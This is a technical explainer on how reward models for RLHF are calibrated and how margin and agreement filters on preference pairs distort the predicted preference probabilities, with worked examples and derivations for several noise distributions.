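# Reward model calibration when training pairs are selected on the reward itself

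## Reward models, preference probabilities and calibration

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. A higher reward is supposed to mean that people would like the response better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers train a reward model on those comparisons, and an optimiser then adjusts a language model so that its responses get higher rewards.

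The gap between two rewards can also be converted into a probability that predicts how often judges would prefer one response to the other. Many developers train only on pairs in which one response scores far above the other. This selection can make the predicted probabilities inaccurate while leaving the ranking of responses mostly intact.

### From a pair of responses to a probability

A training example consists of a prompt, the response a judge chose and the response the judge rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard design, in which developers attach a small linear layer to a language model to turn its internal state at the end of the text into one score. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and training uses only the difference between the scores.

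Getting from a difference to a probability takes an assumption. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and item i beats item j with a probability equal to i's share of their combined strength. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by the first term, and the result is

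$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores one response at 3.2 and the other at 2.2. The predicted difference Δ is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model forecasts that judges will prefer the first response 73 percent of the time. Scores of 103.2 and 102.2 would give the same forecast. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

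The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the judge actually did:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the pair above, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the first response and 1.31 if the judge chose the second. A single comparison can only push the chosen response's reward up relative to the other's, because the loss keeps falling as that difference grows. Disagreement between judges limits the difference. If 73 of 100 judges choose the first response, the slope of the average loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 0.73, which is zero when the forecast equals 0.73. This happens at Δ = log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is the log-odds of the judges' preference. Here, the true reward difference, d, means the log-odds among the judges whose choices the model is meant to predict.

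The loss has the right minimum only relative to its labels, because a reward model trained to convergence learns the log-odds of the data it saw. Real datasets usually don't have 100 judges comparing the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical response appears in just one comparison. The disagreement that limits Δ therefore has to come from other pairs that the network represents similarly.

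Sun and colleagues also state the formula's assumptions about annotators. Every response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to both utilities and picks the larger total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across randomly drawn annotators. If that difference followed a standard Gaussian distribution instead, a utility difference of 1 would mean a preference probability of 0.84 rather than 0.73. Defining d as log-odds avoids some of these assumptions, since any split short of unanimity has log-odds, but it still requires additivity. If response A beats B with log-odds of 1, and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A has to beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88 percent of the time, and real judges' preferences may not fit this pattern.

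### Checking the forecasts

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather service forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain on each of many days, it should rain on about 70 percent of them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most machine learning work now follows, and for preference pairs it reads

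$$P(\text{first response preferred} \mid \sigma(\Delta)=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p$$

No finite test set contains enough pairs at exactly p = 0.73 to check this, so evaluators group pairs with similar predictions into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's observed frequency against its average prediction, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance of these points from the diagonal, weighted by each bin's share of the pairs.

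For each of the 200 pairs in an invented test set, we record the probability that the model gives to the response it scores higher and whether the judge chose that response.

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Judge agreed | Gap | Gap × share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 20 (0.50) | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 30 (0.60) | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
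| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 26 (0.65) | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 28 (0.70) | 0.15 | 0.0300 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 30 | 0.95 | 24 (0.80) | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.095. The forecast exceeds the frequency in every bin, so this model is overconfident, and its overconfidence grows as the forecasts move further from 0.5.

ECE is a crude measure of calibration, partly because it depends on how predictions are binned. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a toy example of nine predictions in which going from five bins to ten leaves half the bins empty and two with a single case each. Bins that hold equal numbers of cases reduce the bias but don't remove the dependence on bin choice. For preference data, ECE also depends on which pairs are in the test set. A bin with few pairs barely affects the total, so a model whose forecasts for close pairs are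 badly off can still get a low ECE if the test set has hardly any close pairs.

### When every label is 1

Unlike ordinary classification data, preference datasets usually store the label in the order of each pair, as (chosen, rejected). An evaluator who forecasts whether the first response wins will therefore find that it won every time.

In the table's third row, the judge chose the higher-scoring response in 26 of 40 pairs. That calculation gives these pairs a forecast of about 0.75 and the 14 where the judge chose the lower-scoring response a forecast of about 0.25, all with the label 1. The observed frequency in the bin around 0.75 is then 100 percent, which makes an overconfident model look underconfident. Over all 200 pairs, the supposed ECE is 0.41 instead of 0.095. This figure doesn't measure calibration, because only a model that gives every chosen response a probability of 1 could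 bring it to zero.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, describe this problem and a fix, which is to enter each pair twice, once in the stored order with the label 1 and once reversed with the label 0. The bin around 0.75 then holds 26 ones and 14 zeros, which matches the 65 percent in the table. The table uses an alternative method that gives the same ECE, taking only the model's confidence in whichever response it scores higher. Scoring in both orders has the small advantage of filling the whole range from 0 to 1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, notes that the resulting diagram is symmetric about its midpoint. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal in this diagram.

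### Ranking accuracy needs less

The usual score for a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of Δ, while calibration also depends on its size. Doubling every reward leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but raises the forecast for a pair that had Δ = 1 from 0.73 to 0.88.

Some uses of a reward model need only the sign of the reward difference Δ. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any rescaling that preserves order, because it is used to pick the better response. This is right for choosing the best of several finished candidates, but less clearly so when a later step uses the size of the reward or treats σ(Δ) as a probability.

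Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues found that during part of the training of a 110-layer image classifier, test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while log loss on the test images, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, got worse. Conversely, a reward model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero but is useless for ranking.

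An experiment by Shen and colleagues shows that a reward model's calibration can change substantially with little change in its accuracy. They flipped 30 percent of the training labels at random. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, models of several sizes kept between 93 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy, while ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Random flipping at that rate turns a true preference of 0.9 into 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. Every probability moves towards 0.5 without crossing it, so the ranking stays the same and an overconfident model becomes less overconfident. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration and accuracy correlate strongly but imperfectly across the models on RewardBench 2, a public leaderboard.

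### Whose choices count

A definition of preference probability as the frequency with which judges choose a response must specify which judges. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define the true probability for a pair as the chance that an annotator drawn at random from a stated population prefers the second response to the first. The split might be 50/50 for a contentious pair and 80/20 for a clear but not unanimous one.

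Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which two annotators agreed 73 percent of the time on responses to general instructions and 76 percent of the time on summaries. If every pair of responses split the annotators in the same proportion, 73 percent agreement would imply a split of about 84 to 16, or a true reward difference of roughly 1.7. In practice, annotators are nearly unanimous on some pairs and almost evenly split on others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disagreements by cause and traced most of them to things like underspecified tasks and differing tastes in style rather than to carelessness.

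If a single annotator would always give the same answer to the same pair, the true probability is 0 or 1 and d is infinite. A forecast of 0.73 then reflects only the model's uncertainty about that annotator's answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a reward-learning method designed mainly for a single annotator. On labels from a crowd, neither this method nor those it was compared with fitted the data well.

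An AI judge that returns one verdict per pair raises the same difficulty. Li and colleagues object that such judges reduce a range of opinions to the majority answer, and they train judges to output probabilities instead. But they lacked datasets with enough human votes per pair, so they used votes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target. Gemini voted ten times on each test pair under randomly sampled personas. A judge that matches those votes is calibrated to Gemini's simulation of human votes, and may not be calibrated to real people's votes.

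*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) objects to summarizing a divided population with a single reward. The objection seems stronger on who disagrees than on how many do. A single Δ of 0.4 can match a 60/40 split, but it doesn't show whether the same 40 percent are in the minority every time. The paper's criterion is also stricter than ECE, since it compares the forecast with the annotators' split on each pair. If the true probabilities for two pairs are 0.55 and 0.95 and a model outputs 0.75 for both, a bin containing the two looks calibrated because the average is right, even though each forecast is off by 0.20.

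The right target population depends partly on what annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the pool doesn't need to be representative. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, the pool matters for what its members know. If they hold some authority of their own, the pool works like a small legislature and should resemble the community. A reward model can favour some groups even when its designers don't state a target population. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with the survey opinions of different social groups and found that the models consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others'.

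### The problem with close pairs

Suppose an AI judge marks every response out of 10. The response with the higher mark becomes the chosen one, and the developer drops every pair whose marks differ by less than 2 points. The gap in marks is the margin m, and the cut-off of 2 is the threshold τ. The marks are noisy, and a response that gets a 6 on one run might get a 7 on the next. The same noisy marks determine both which response wins and whether the pair stays in the data. Econometricians call this selection on the outcome and have studied it since the 1950s. The developer trains a reward model on the remaining pairs and then gives it a close pair, one that the target judges would split 55 to 45. A calibrated model would return 0.55, which requires a Δ of 0.2. But nearly all the pairs that could have taught the model such a small difference were dropped, and the rest stayed because noise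 had pushed their marks apart. How far from 0.55 will the model's forecast be, and can the developer correct it without recovering the dropped pairs?

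## How margin filters work and what each one selects on

A margin filter computes a gap for every candidate pair and keeps the pairs whose gap falls in a chosen range. Developers disagree about the right range, and some train on pairs that others discard. Calibration depends on both the range and the source of the gap, especially on whether noise in the gap also affects the label.

### The filters in use

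The simplest filter sets a minimum gap in an AI judge's ratings. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, used one in Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeatedly generates responses, rates them and trains on the resulting pairs. For each prompt, the language model in training writes five responses and a stronger model, GPT-4o, writes one. GPT-4o then rates all six from 0 to 6. Any response rated 5 or more can be the chosen one, and any response rated at least 2 points below it becomes a rejected one. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes a language model for reading scanned documents, applies a similar rule to 237,260 candidate pairs. The better response must score at least 900 and lead by at least 200, with the stated aim of increasing the signal and reducing the noise. The developers set no maximum gap because they thought very unequal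 pairs were still informative when the better response was good.

Other developers calculate the gap from an existing reward model's scores. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, eva. It keeps the pairs with the largest gaps between their two rewards and has the language model rewrite their prompts to produce more training pairs.

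Many of these pipelines feed the surviving pairs to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same logistic loss as a reward model, so a filter changes its training labels in the same way. DPO also defines an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under the starting model.

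Some filters keep a middle band of margins. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) measures the gap between the log-probabilities that a reference language model assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. It keeps the central 95 percent of pairs, with gaps from −0.174 to 0.208, on the grounds that extreme pairs are less useful for training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more systematically. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained a separate model on each possible pairing of seven points in the reward distribution. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

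For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues got their best win rate, 48.18 percent, by pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean reward with one two standard deviations below it. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as in the usual best-of-N recipe, gave 43.11 percent. A smaller gap, pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave 34.63 percent. The medium gap did best of these three, but the size of the gap may not be what lowered the win rate of the widest pairs. Pairing the highest-scoring response with one two standard deviations below the mean gave 48.12 percent, almost the same as the best, so the drop came from using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

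Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the roughly 10 percent of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. The gradient of the DPO loss for a pair is proportional to σ(−Δ), where Δ is the scaled gap in implicit reward, so a pair that the model already separates widely contributes little. Training on the small-gap pairs beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of their comparisons, which covered both reward models and language models trained with DPO.

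Huang and colleagues noticed that selecting for large gaps can keep a pair that selecting for small gaps would discard, and vice versa. A large gap in an external reward model's scores suggests a strong preference, while a small implicit gap suggests that the language model hasn't learned that preference yet. They subtract the implicit gap from the external one and keep the 40 percent of pairs with the highest results. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40 percent raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for another.

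### A margin sweep in Direct Nash Optimization

Tsai and colleagues also tried five different minimum gaps in one pipeline.

| Minimum gap | Selected pairs | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Average rating of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.60 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.72 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 38.99 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.38 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.13 | 0.92 |

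Tsai and colleagues (2024) compared filters with different minimum gaps, running each setting once. The strictest filter removed almost 99 percent of the pairs that the loosest one kept, but the win rate changed by at most 2.4 points and showed no clear trend. With only one run per setting, differences this small could be chance. They did not train on unfiltered pairs, and even a minimum gap of 1 drops every tie. They report that the original 2024 work on the method compared filtering with training on all pairs and found that filtering helped.

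The sweep measures only how often GPT-4o prefers the trained model's answers, so it gives no direct evidence about calibration. The reason for the filter is relevant to calibration, though. In theory, Direct Nash Optimization trains on a probability for each pair. The practical version replaces that probability with a certain win for the chosen response, which is a good approximation only when the probability is close to 1, and the filter is meant to select such pairs. Tsai and colleagues point out that a large gap on a 0-to-6 rating scale doesn't guarantee a probability close to 1. If GPT-4o rates two responses 2 points apart but people would split 70 to 30, the pair is still labeled as a certain win.

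### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to distrust close pairs. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) cite earlier estimates that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are wrong. To study the effect of these errors, they trained a large reward model, treated its scores as the truth and simulated three annotators who err in different ways. The first flips the correct label at a fixed rate. The second chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and so errs mostly on close pairs. The third adds Gaussian noise to each response's score and picks the higher total. At high error rates, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels could lower the trained language model's win rate by 20 to 30 points.

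Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose true scores implied a preference probability above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter removed more than half the pairs but consistently improved results for Bradley–Terry and Gaussian errors. It didn't help against random flips, which affect clear and close pairs alike. A threshold of 0.99 made results worse in every setting because too few pairs remained.

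This is strong evidence that filtering can help, but the filter used the true scores, which no developer has. Someone with only the third annotator's noisy scores would have to filter on those. The experiment also counts every choice of the lower-scoring response as an error. On its summarisation task, an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly would be "wrong" on 20 to 25 percent of pairs. A reward model needs those choices to learn that a pair splits 60 to 40 rather than 95 to 5. Removing them makes it easier to learn which response is better, but discards the evidence about how much better it is.

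Theory also suggests that clear preferences make rankings easier to learn. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the reward difference is smaller than the true difference. An error of 0.5 can reverse a pair with d = 0.2 but not a pair with d = 2. When they spaced the true scores of 16 simulated items evenly, without changing the order, a small neural network ranked the items more accurately from the same number of comparisons. Accuracy improved most on the closest pairs, and the advantage shrank as the data grew.

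*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward a system loses when it fails to choose the best response. Without any assumption about how clear the preferences are, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the estimated rewards. As preferences become clearer, the bound approaches the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.001, the bound shrinks from order 0.1 toward order 0.001.

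Both results compare a population with clear preferences to one with close preferences, and neither is about discarding data. A filter doesn't turn the second population into the first, because the trained model will still have to score close pairs in use. Both results also concern only the choice of response, not whether the predicted probabilities are right.

### How a filter changes the surviving labels

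Take a single pair for which the target judges prefer the first response with log-odds d. The filter keeps the pair with some probability, which may depend on which response won. By Bayes' rule, the odds among the labels that survive are

$$\frac{P(\text{first preferred}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{second preferred}\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{P(\text{first preferred})}{P(\text{second preferred})}\times\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{first preferred})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{second preferred})}$$

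The overall probability of keeping the pair would appear in both the numerator and the denominator on the left, so it cancels. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{retained log-odds}=d+\log\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{first preferred})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{second preferred})}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 judges prefer the first response, so d is about 0.41. The filter keeps half the labels favouring the first response and a quarter of those favouring the second. That leaves 30 labels for the first and 10 for the second, a 75/25 split with log-odds of 1.10. This exceeds d by 0.69, or log 2, because the filter was twice as likely to keep a label for the first response. A filter that kept a tenth of both kinds would leave far less data but the same 60/40 split.

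All the probabilities in the formula are for the given pair, so a check on the whole dataset can't replace them. If the two responses come in random order, the filter will keep about as many wins for first responses as for second responses overall, even if it badly distorts individual pairs.

The formula also assumes that the target judges supply the labels. If an AI judge or a reward model supplies them instead, its log-odds replace d. Any disagreement between the substitute and the target judges then adds another error, which would exist even without a filter.

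### Margins that ignore the labels

Suppose crowd workers supply the labels, and the developer computes the margin with an existing reward model that was not trained on those labels. The margin is then a fixed function of the two responses, so whether a pair passes the filter doesn't depend on which response the workers chose. For any pair that passes, both probabilities in the formula are 1, the log of their ratio is zero, and the retained log-odds equal d. The retained log-odds still equal d if the margin is noisy, as long as the noise is independent of the workers' choices.

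The filter that Gao and colleagues tested seems to have ignored the labels. When labels were flipped at random, the share of wrong labels stayed the same at every threshold. A filter that took the labels into account would have removed more of the flipped ones.

In this arrangement, the labels can also correct the scorer. If the existing reward model wrongly scores one response far above another, the filter keeps the pair, along with the workers' split labels. A new model trained on that pair can learn that people find it close. However, the new model loses coverage because it never sees the pairs that the old model scored as close.

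### Keeping only labels that a second score supports

Another kind of filter keeps a pair only if the label and an independent score favour the same response. Let q be the probability that the score favours the first response. The filter keeps a label for the first response with probability q and a label for the second with probability 1 − q. The extra term in the formula is therefore log(q/(1 − q)), so the filter adds the score's log-odds to the judges' log-odds.

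If the score behaves like one more judge drawn from the same population, its log-odds are also d, and the retained log-odds are 2d. A pair that splits 73/27 before filtering will split 88/12 afterwards. If the scorer is a fixed reward model, q is either 0 or 1 and the retained log-odds are infinite. Every surviving label then matches the model's preference, and the judges affect only how many such pairs survive.

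In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied agreement filters to tens of millions of public preference pairs. One rule keeps a pair if its label matches a reward model trained on human-verified data and either a group of AI judges or their best reward model so far. They also tried reusing discarded pairs with the labels reversed. With a single fixed scorer, reversal would recover all the discarded pairs, but every label in the dataset would then match the scorer's ranking.

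Curation worked very well for ranking. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and adding reversed pairs raised the average to 88.6. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. These results from Liu and colleagues are some of the best evidence that curation improves reward models, but the benchmarks mainly measure ranking accuracy, so they provide little evidence about calibration.

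A filter can also select on the label through the sign of the gap. Qi and colleagues subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen response's, without taking the absolute value, and keep the pairs with the lowest gaps. Suppose the scoring model puts the first response 5 points ahead. If the label favours the first response, the gap is +5 and the filter drops the pair. If the label favours the second, the gap is −5 and the pair is among the first selected. Among pairs with widely separated scores, the filter therefore keeps only those whose labels contradict the scoring model. If the model disagrees with more than 10 percent of the labels in a dataset, a filter that keeps the lowest 10 percent of gaps keeps only such pairs.

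This may be an unintended side effect, since Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable and base their argument mainly on positive ones. It makes their good results harder to interpret. One possible explanation is that the scorer makes systematic errors, which the contradicting labels correct.

The band in *P$^2$-DPO* also uses signed gaps, but it is almost symmetric about zero, so the effect is small. The filter keeps every pair whose two responses differ by less than 0.174 in log-probability under the reference model, and drops every pair that differs by more than 0.208. Between those values, it keeps a pair only if the label favours the more probable response.

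### One noisy score for the label and the margin

In the pipeline of Tsai and colleagues, as in the earlier example with marks out of 10, the same ratings determine the winner and decide whether the pair survives. Let m be the first response's rating minus the second's. The first response wins if m is positive, and the pair survives if m is at least τ or at most −τ. A win for the first response therefore survives with probability P(m ≥ τ)/P(m > 0), and a win for the second with probability P(m ≤ −τ)/P(m < 0). If the judge's verdicts match the target population's, so that d is the log of P(m > 0)/P(m < 0), most of the formula cancels and leaves

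$$\text{retained log-odds}=\log\frac{P(m\ge\tau)}{P(m\le-\tau)}$$

A reward model trained on pairs with a margin of at least τ learns how often each response wins by at least that margin, but the developer wanted to know how often it wins by any margin.

If an AI judge rates the same pair 100 times, the first response might lead by 2 or more points in 24 runs and by 1 point in 31, while the second leads by 2 or more points in 16 runs and by 1 point in 29. The first response wins 55 of the 100 runs, so the log-odds d are 0.20. A threshold of 2 keeps only the 24 large wins for the first response and the 16 for the second. Among these retained runs, the split is 60/40 and the log-odds are 0.41, about twice d.

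This filter selects on the outcome in the strict sense, because it cuts off part of the variable whose sign is the label. An agreement filter also depends on the label, but it compares the label with a separate score. The size of the distortion depends on how quickly large values of m become rare, and so on the shape of the noise as well as its amount.

Tsai and colleagues require a lead of only 1 point, instead of 2, when a student response beats the teacher's. In the invented example, let the first response be the student's and the second the teacher's, and assume that every winner scores at least 5. All 55 of the student's wins pass the filter, but only 16 of the teacher's do, so a nearly even pair becomes a 77/23 win for the student. Tsai and colleagues chose the lower threshold because GPT-4o tends to overrate its own responses, so the shift may offset a real bias. They acknowledge that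 the ratings alone can't show whether a given gap comes from bias or quality.

### What noise means when the scorer is a fixed network

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, whereas an AI judge that samples its answers can give a different rating on each run. Huang and colleagues note that labels from a reward model are deterministic. Because the winner of each pair is already certain before filtering, no filter can make the label more certain.

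The noise in this case is the scorer's error, meaning the part of m that doesn't reflect d. It is fixed for any one pair but varies from pair to pair. In an example Huang and colleagues give from a public dataset, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. Scoring the pair again would give 6.2 again. But a new reward model also learns from other pairs that its network represents similarly. If the scorer was right about some of those pairs and wrong about others, their labels conflict, and Δ stays finite. The probabilities in the formula then describe the whole group of similarly represented pairs. The Gaussian annotator in Gao and colleagues' experiment represents this kind of error.

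The filter selects on the scorer's error just as it selects on run-to-run noise. It keeps pairs whose gaps the error has inflated, such as the 6.2-point mistake, and drops pairs whose gaps the error has shrunk.

How much of the error counts as noise depends on the new model as well as on the scorer. If the new model could reproduce the scorer's verdict on every pair, it could fit all the labels, and Δ would grow until regularisation or the end of training stopped it. Some labels will be unpredictable to a model that can't represent everything the scorer responds to. Some errors also recur across many pairs. For instance, Tsai and colleagues always list GPT-4o's own response last when they ask for ratings, so repeated runs won't average away any bias the judge has towards the last position.

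### Margins from a model trained on the same labels

A developer without an outside scorer might train a first reward model on the available labels, use it to score the same pairs, and train a second reward model on the pairs with large margins. These margins depend partly on the labels as well as on the responses, because the first model partly memorises its training data. Memorisation pushes each pair's margin towards agreement with its existing label.

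Let g be the gap that the first model would have given if it had never seen the pair, and λ the amount that memorisation adds in the label's favour. The margin is g + λ if the first response won and g − λ if the second won. Take λ = 0.5, a threshold of 2 and a pair with g = 1.8. The margin is 2.3 if the first response won, so the filter keeps the pair, and 1.3 if the second won, so the filter drops it. For all pairs with g between 1.5 and 2.5, the filter keeps only those whose label agrees with g. Above 2.5 it keeps pairs with either label, and between 0 and 1.5 it drops them all. The filter therefore distorts the labels only in a band around the threshold, which widens as the first model memorises more.

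Scoring pairs in held-out folds reduces this leak. The developer divides the pairs into, say, five folds, trains a model on four, uses it to score the fifth, and repeats until every pair has a score from a model that was not trained on its label. Some of the leak can remain if the same response appears in more than one fold, so all pairs from one prompt should go into the same fold. Liu and colleagues come close to this arrangement in the large automatic stage of their pipeline, because they trained their scoring models on different pairs from the ones they filtered.

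Held-out scoring only makes the margin independent of the pair's own label. If the developer then keeps only pairs whose margin and label favour the same response, the filter still removes dissenting labels, as any agreement filter does.

### Distorted labels and lost coverage

A result that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar published in February 2026 helps to separate what a filter does to the labels from what it does to coverage. They don't assume that the data come from an underlying reward. For each pair, they define the preference probability encoded in the data as the share of comparisons in which the first response is the chosen one. They then prove that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals

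$$\mathcal{L}=C+Z\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big]$$

Here C and Z don't depend on the reward model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probability is from the one in the data and is zero when they match. The expectation weights each pair by how often it appears. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to those in the data under this weighting, which mathematicians call a projection.

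A filter can change the encoded probabilities, the weights, or both. The retained log-odds formula gives the change in the encoded probabilities. A filter whose margin ignores the labels changes only the weights, setting them to zero for the dropped pairs. Agreement filters and filters on a single noisy score usually change both.

Lost coverage can also hurt the ranking. Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a quantity they call connectivity, which is high when any two reward functions that disagree about the test responses must also disagree about the training pairs, so training can distinguish between them. In their simulations, very easy rejected responses lowered connectivity, and accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low. They also trained reward models on public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The model trained on HH-RLHF learned larger margins than the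 one trained on SHP (10.8 against 8.8), but its connectivity was less than a quarter as high, and it ranked 74 percent of the test pairs correctly, against 78 percent for the SHP model.

A model can sometimes infer the preference in a close pair that a filter removed. Suppose A beats C with log-odds of 2.5 and B beats C with log-odds of 2.3. If preferences are additive, A must beat B with log-odds of 0.2, even though the filter removed the comparison between A and B. This works when the margin does not depend on the labels. A filter that distorts the 2.5 and the 2.3 also distorts the difference between them.

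In practice, most responses appear in only one comparison, so there is usually no shared response C and the model has to generalise from similar pairs. Suppose the network can't distinguish a pair with d = 2 from a pair with d = 0.2. If both are in the training data equally often, the best single forecast is the average of 0.88 and 0.55, or about 0.72. If the filter removes the close pair, the forecast for both becomes 0.88, which is 0.33 too high for the close pair, even though every label in the training data records a real preference.

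Real preferences may not be additive either, in which case the fitted model is a compromise between pairs, and the weights on those pairs determine which compromise. Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of simulated preferences so that no reward function could reproduce them exactly. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.066, compared with 0.028 for the additive version, although both models had come close to the same target reward. A minimum-gap filter shifts the compromise to favour pairs with clear preferences over close ones. When one noisy score sets both the label and the margin, the filter can also make additive preferences non-additive, because it generally stretches small and large reward differences by different factors.

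## What filtering does near the decision boundary

How much a filter exaggerates a small reward difference depends mostly on the tail of the noise distribution beyond the threshold. A short calculation derives this distortion from assumptions about the noise and doesn't require training a model.

Take a judge whose gap in marks for a pair is m = d + ε, the true reward difference plus noise. The noise is symmetric about zero, with density f, and F(x) is the probability that it falls below x. As in the single-score pipelines above, m decides both the label and whether the pair survives. The first response wins and survives when ε is at least τ − d, which has probability 1 − F(τ − d). By symmetry, the second wins and survives with probability 1 − F(τ + d). The retained log-odds are therefore

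$$L(d)=\log[1-F(\tau-d)]-\log[1-F(\tau+d)]$$

At d = 0 the two terms cancel, so an evenly split pair stays even. Differentiating at that point gives the factor by which the filter multiplies small differences:

$$L'(0)=\frac{2f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

The ratio f(τ)/(1 − F(τ)) is the hazard rate of the noise at τ, which is the density of the noise at the threshold divided by the probability that the noise exceeds it. Raising d slightly from zero moves a small number of judgements past the threshold on one side and brings a small number back on the other. If few judgements were beyond the threshold at d = 0, these shifts change the odds a lot.

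### The shape of the noise

With logistic noise of unit scale, the first response scores higher with probability σ(d), so the noiseless gap d equals the log-odds exactly. For other kinds of noise, scaling so that f(0) = 1/4 makes the gap and the log-odds approximately equal when the gap is small. The slope at the boundary is then 1 without a filter, and a slope above 1 means overconfidence on close pairs.

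| Noise | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.76 | 1.96 |
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 1.55 | 2.17 | 3.55 |
| Laplace | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cauchy | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

For logistic noise the hazard rate is σ(τ), so the slope is 2σ(τ) and never exceeds 2. For Gaussian noise the slope has no upper limit, because the hazard rate (the inverse Mills ratio, which Heckman's method also uses) grows roughly in proportion to τ. A strict enough filter can therefore make a slight preference look overwhelming.

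Filtering doesn't change the slope at the boundary when the noise is Laplace, because the exponential tails keep the same shape wherever the filter cuts them. This holds only at the boundary. At a noiseless gap of 1, the judge would split 70/30 without a filter and 73/27 with a threshold of 2.

Cauchy noise, which produces occasional enormous errors, reverses the effect once the threshold is high. Most of the large margins then come from those errors, which are almost equally likely to favour either response. A model trained on the pairs that pass the filter is therefore underconfident about close pairs.

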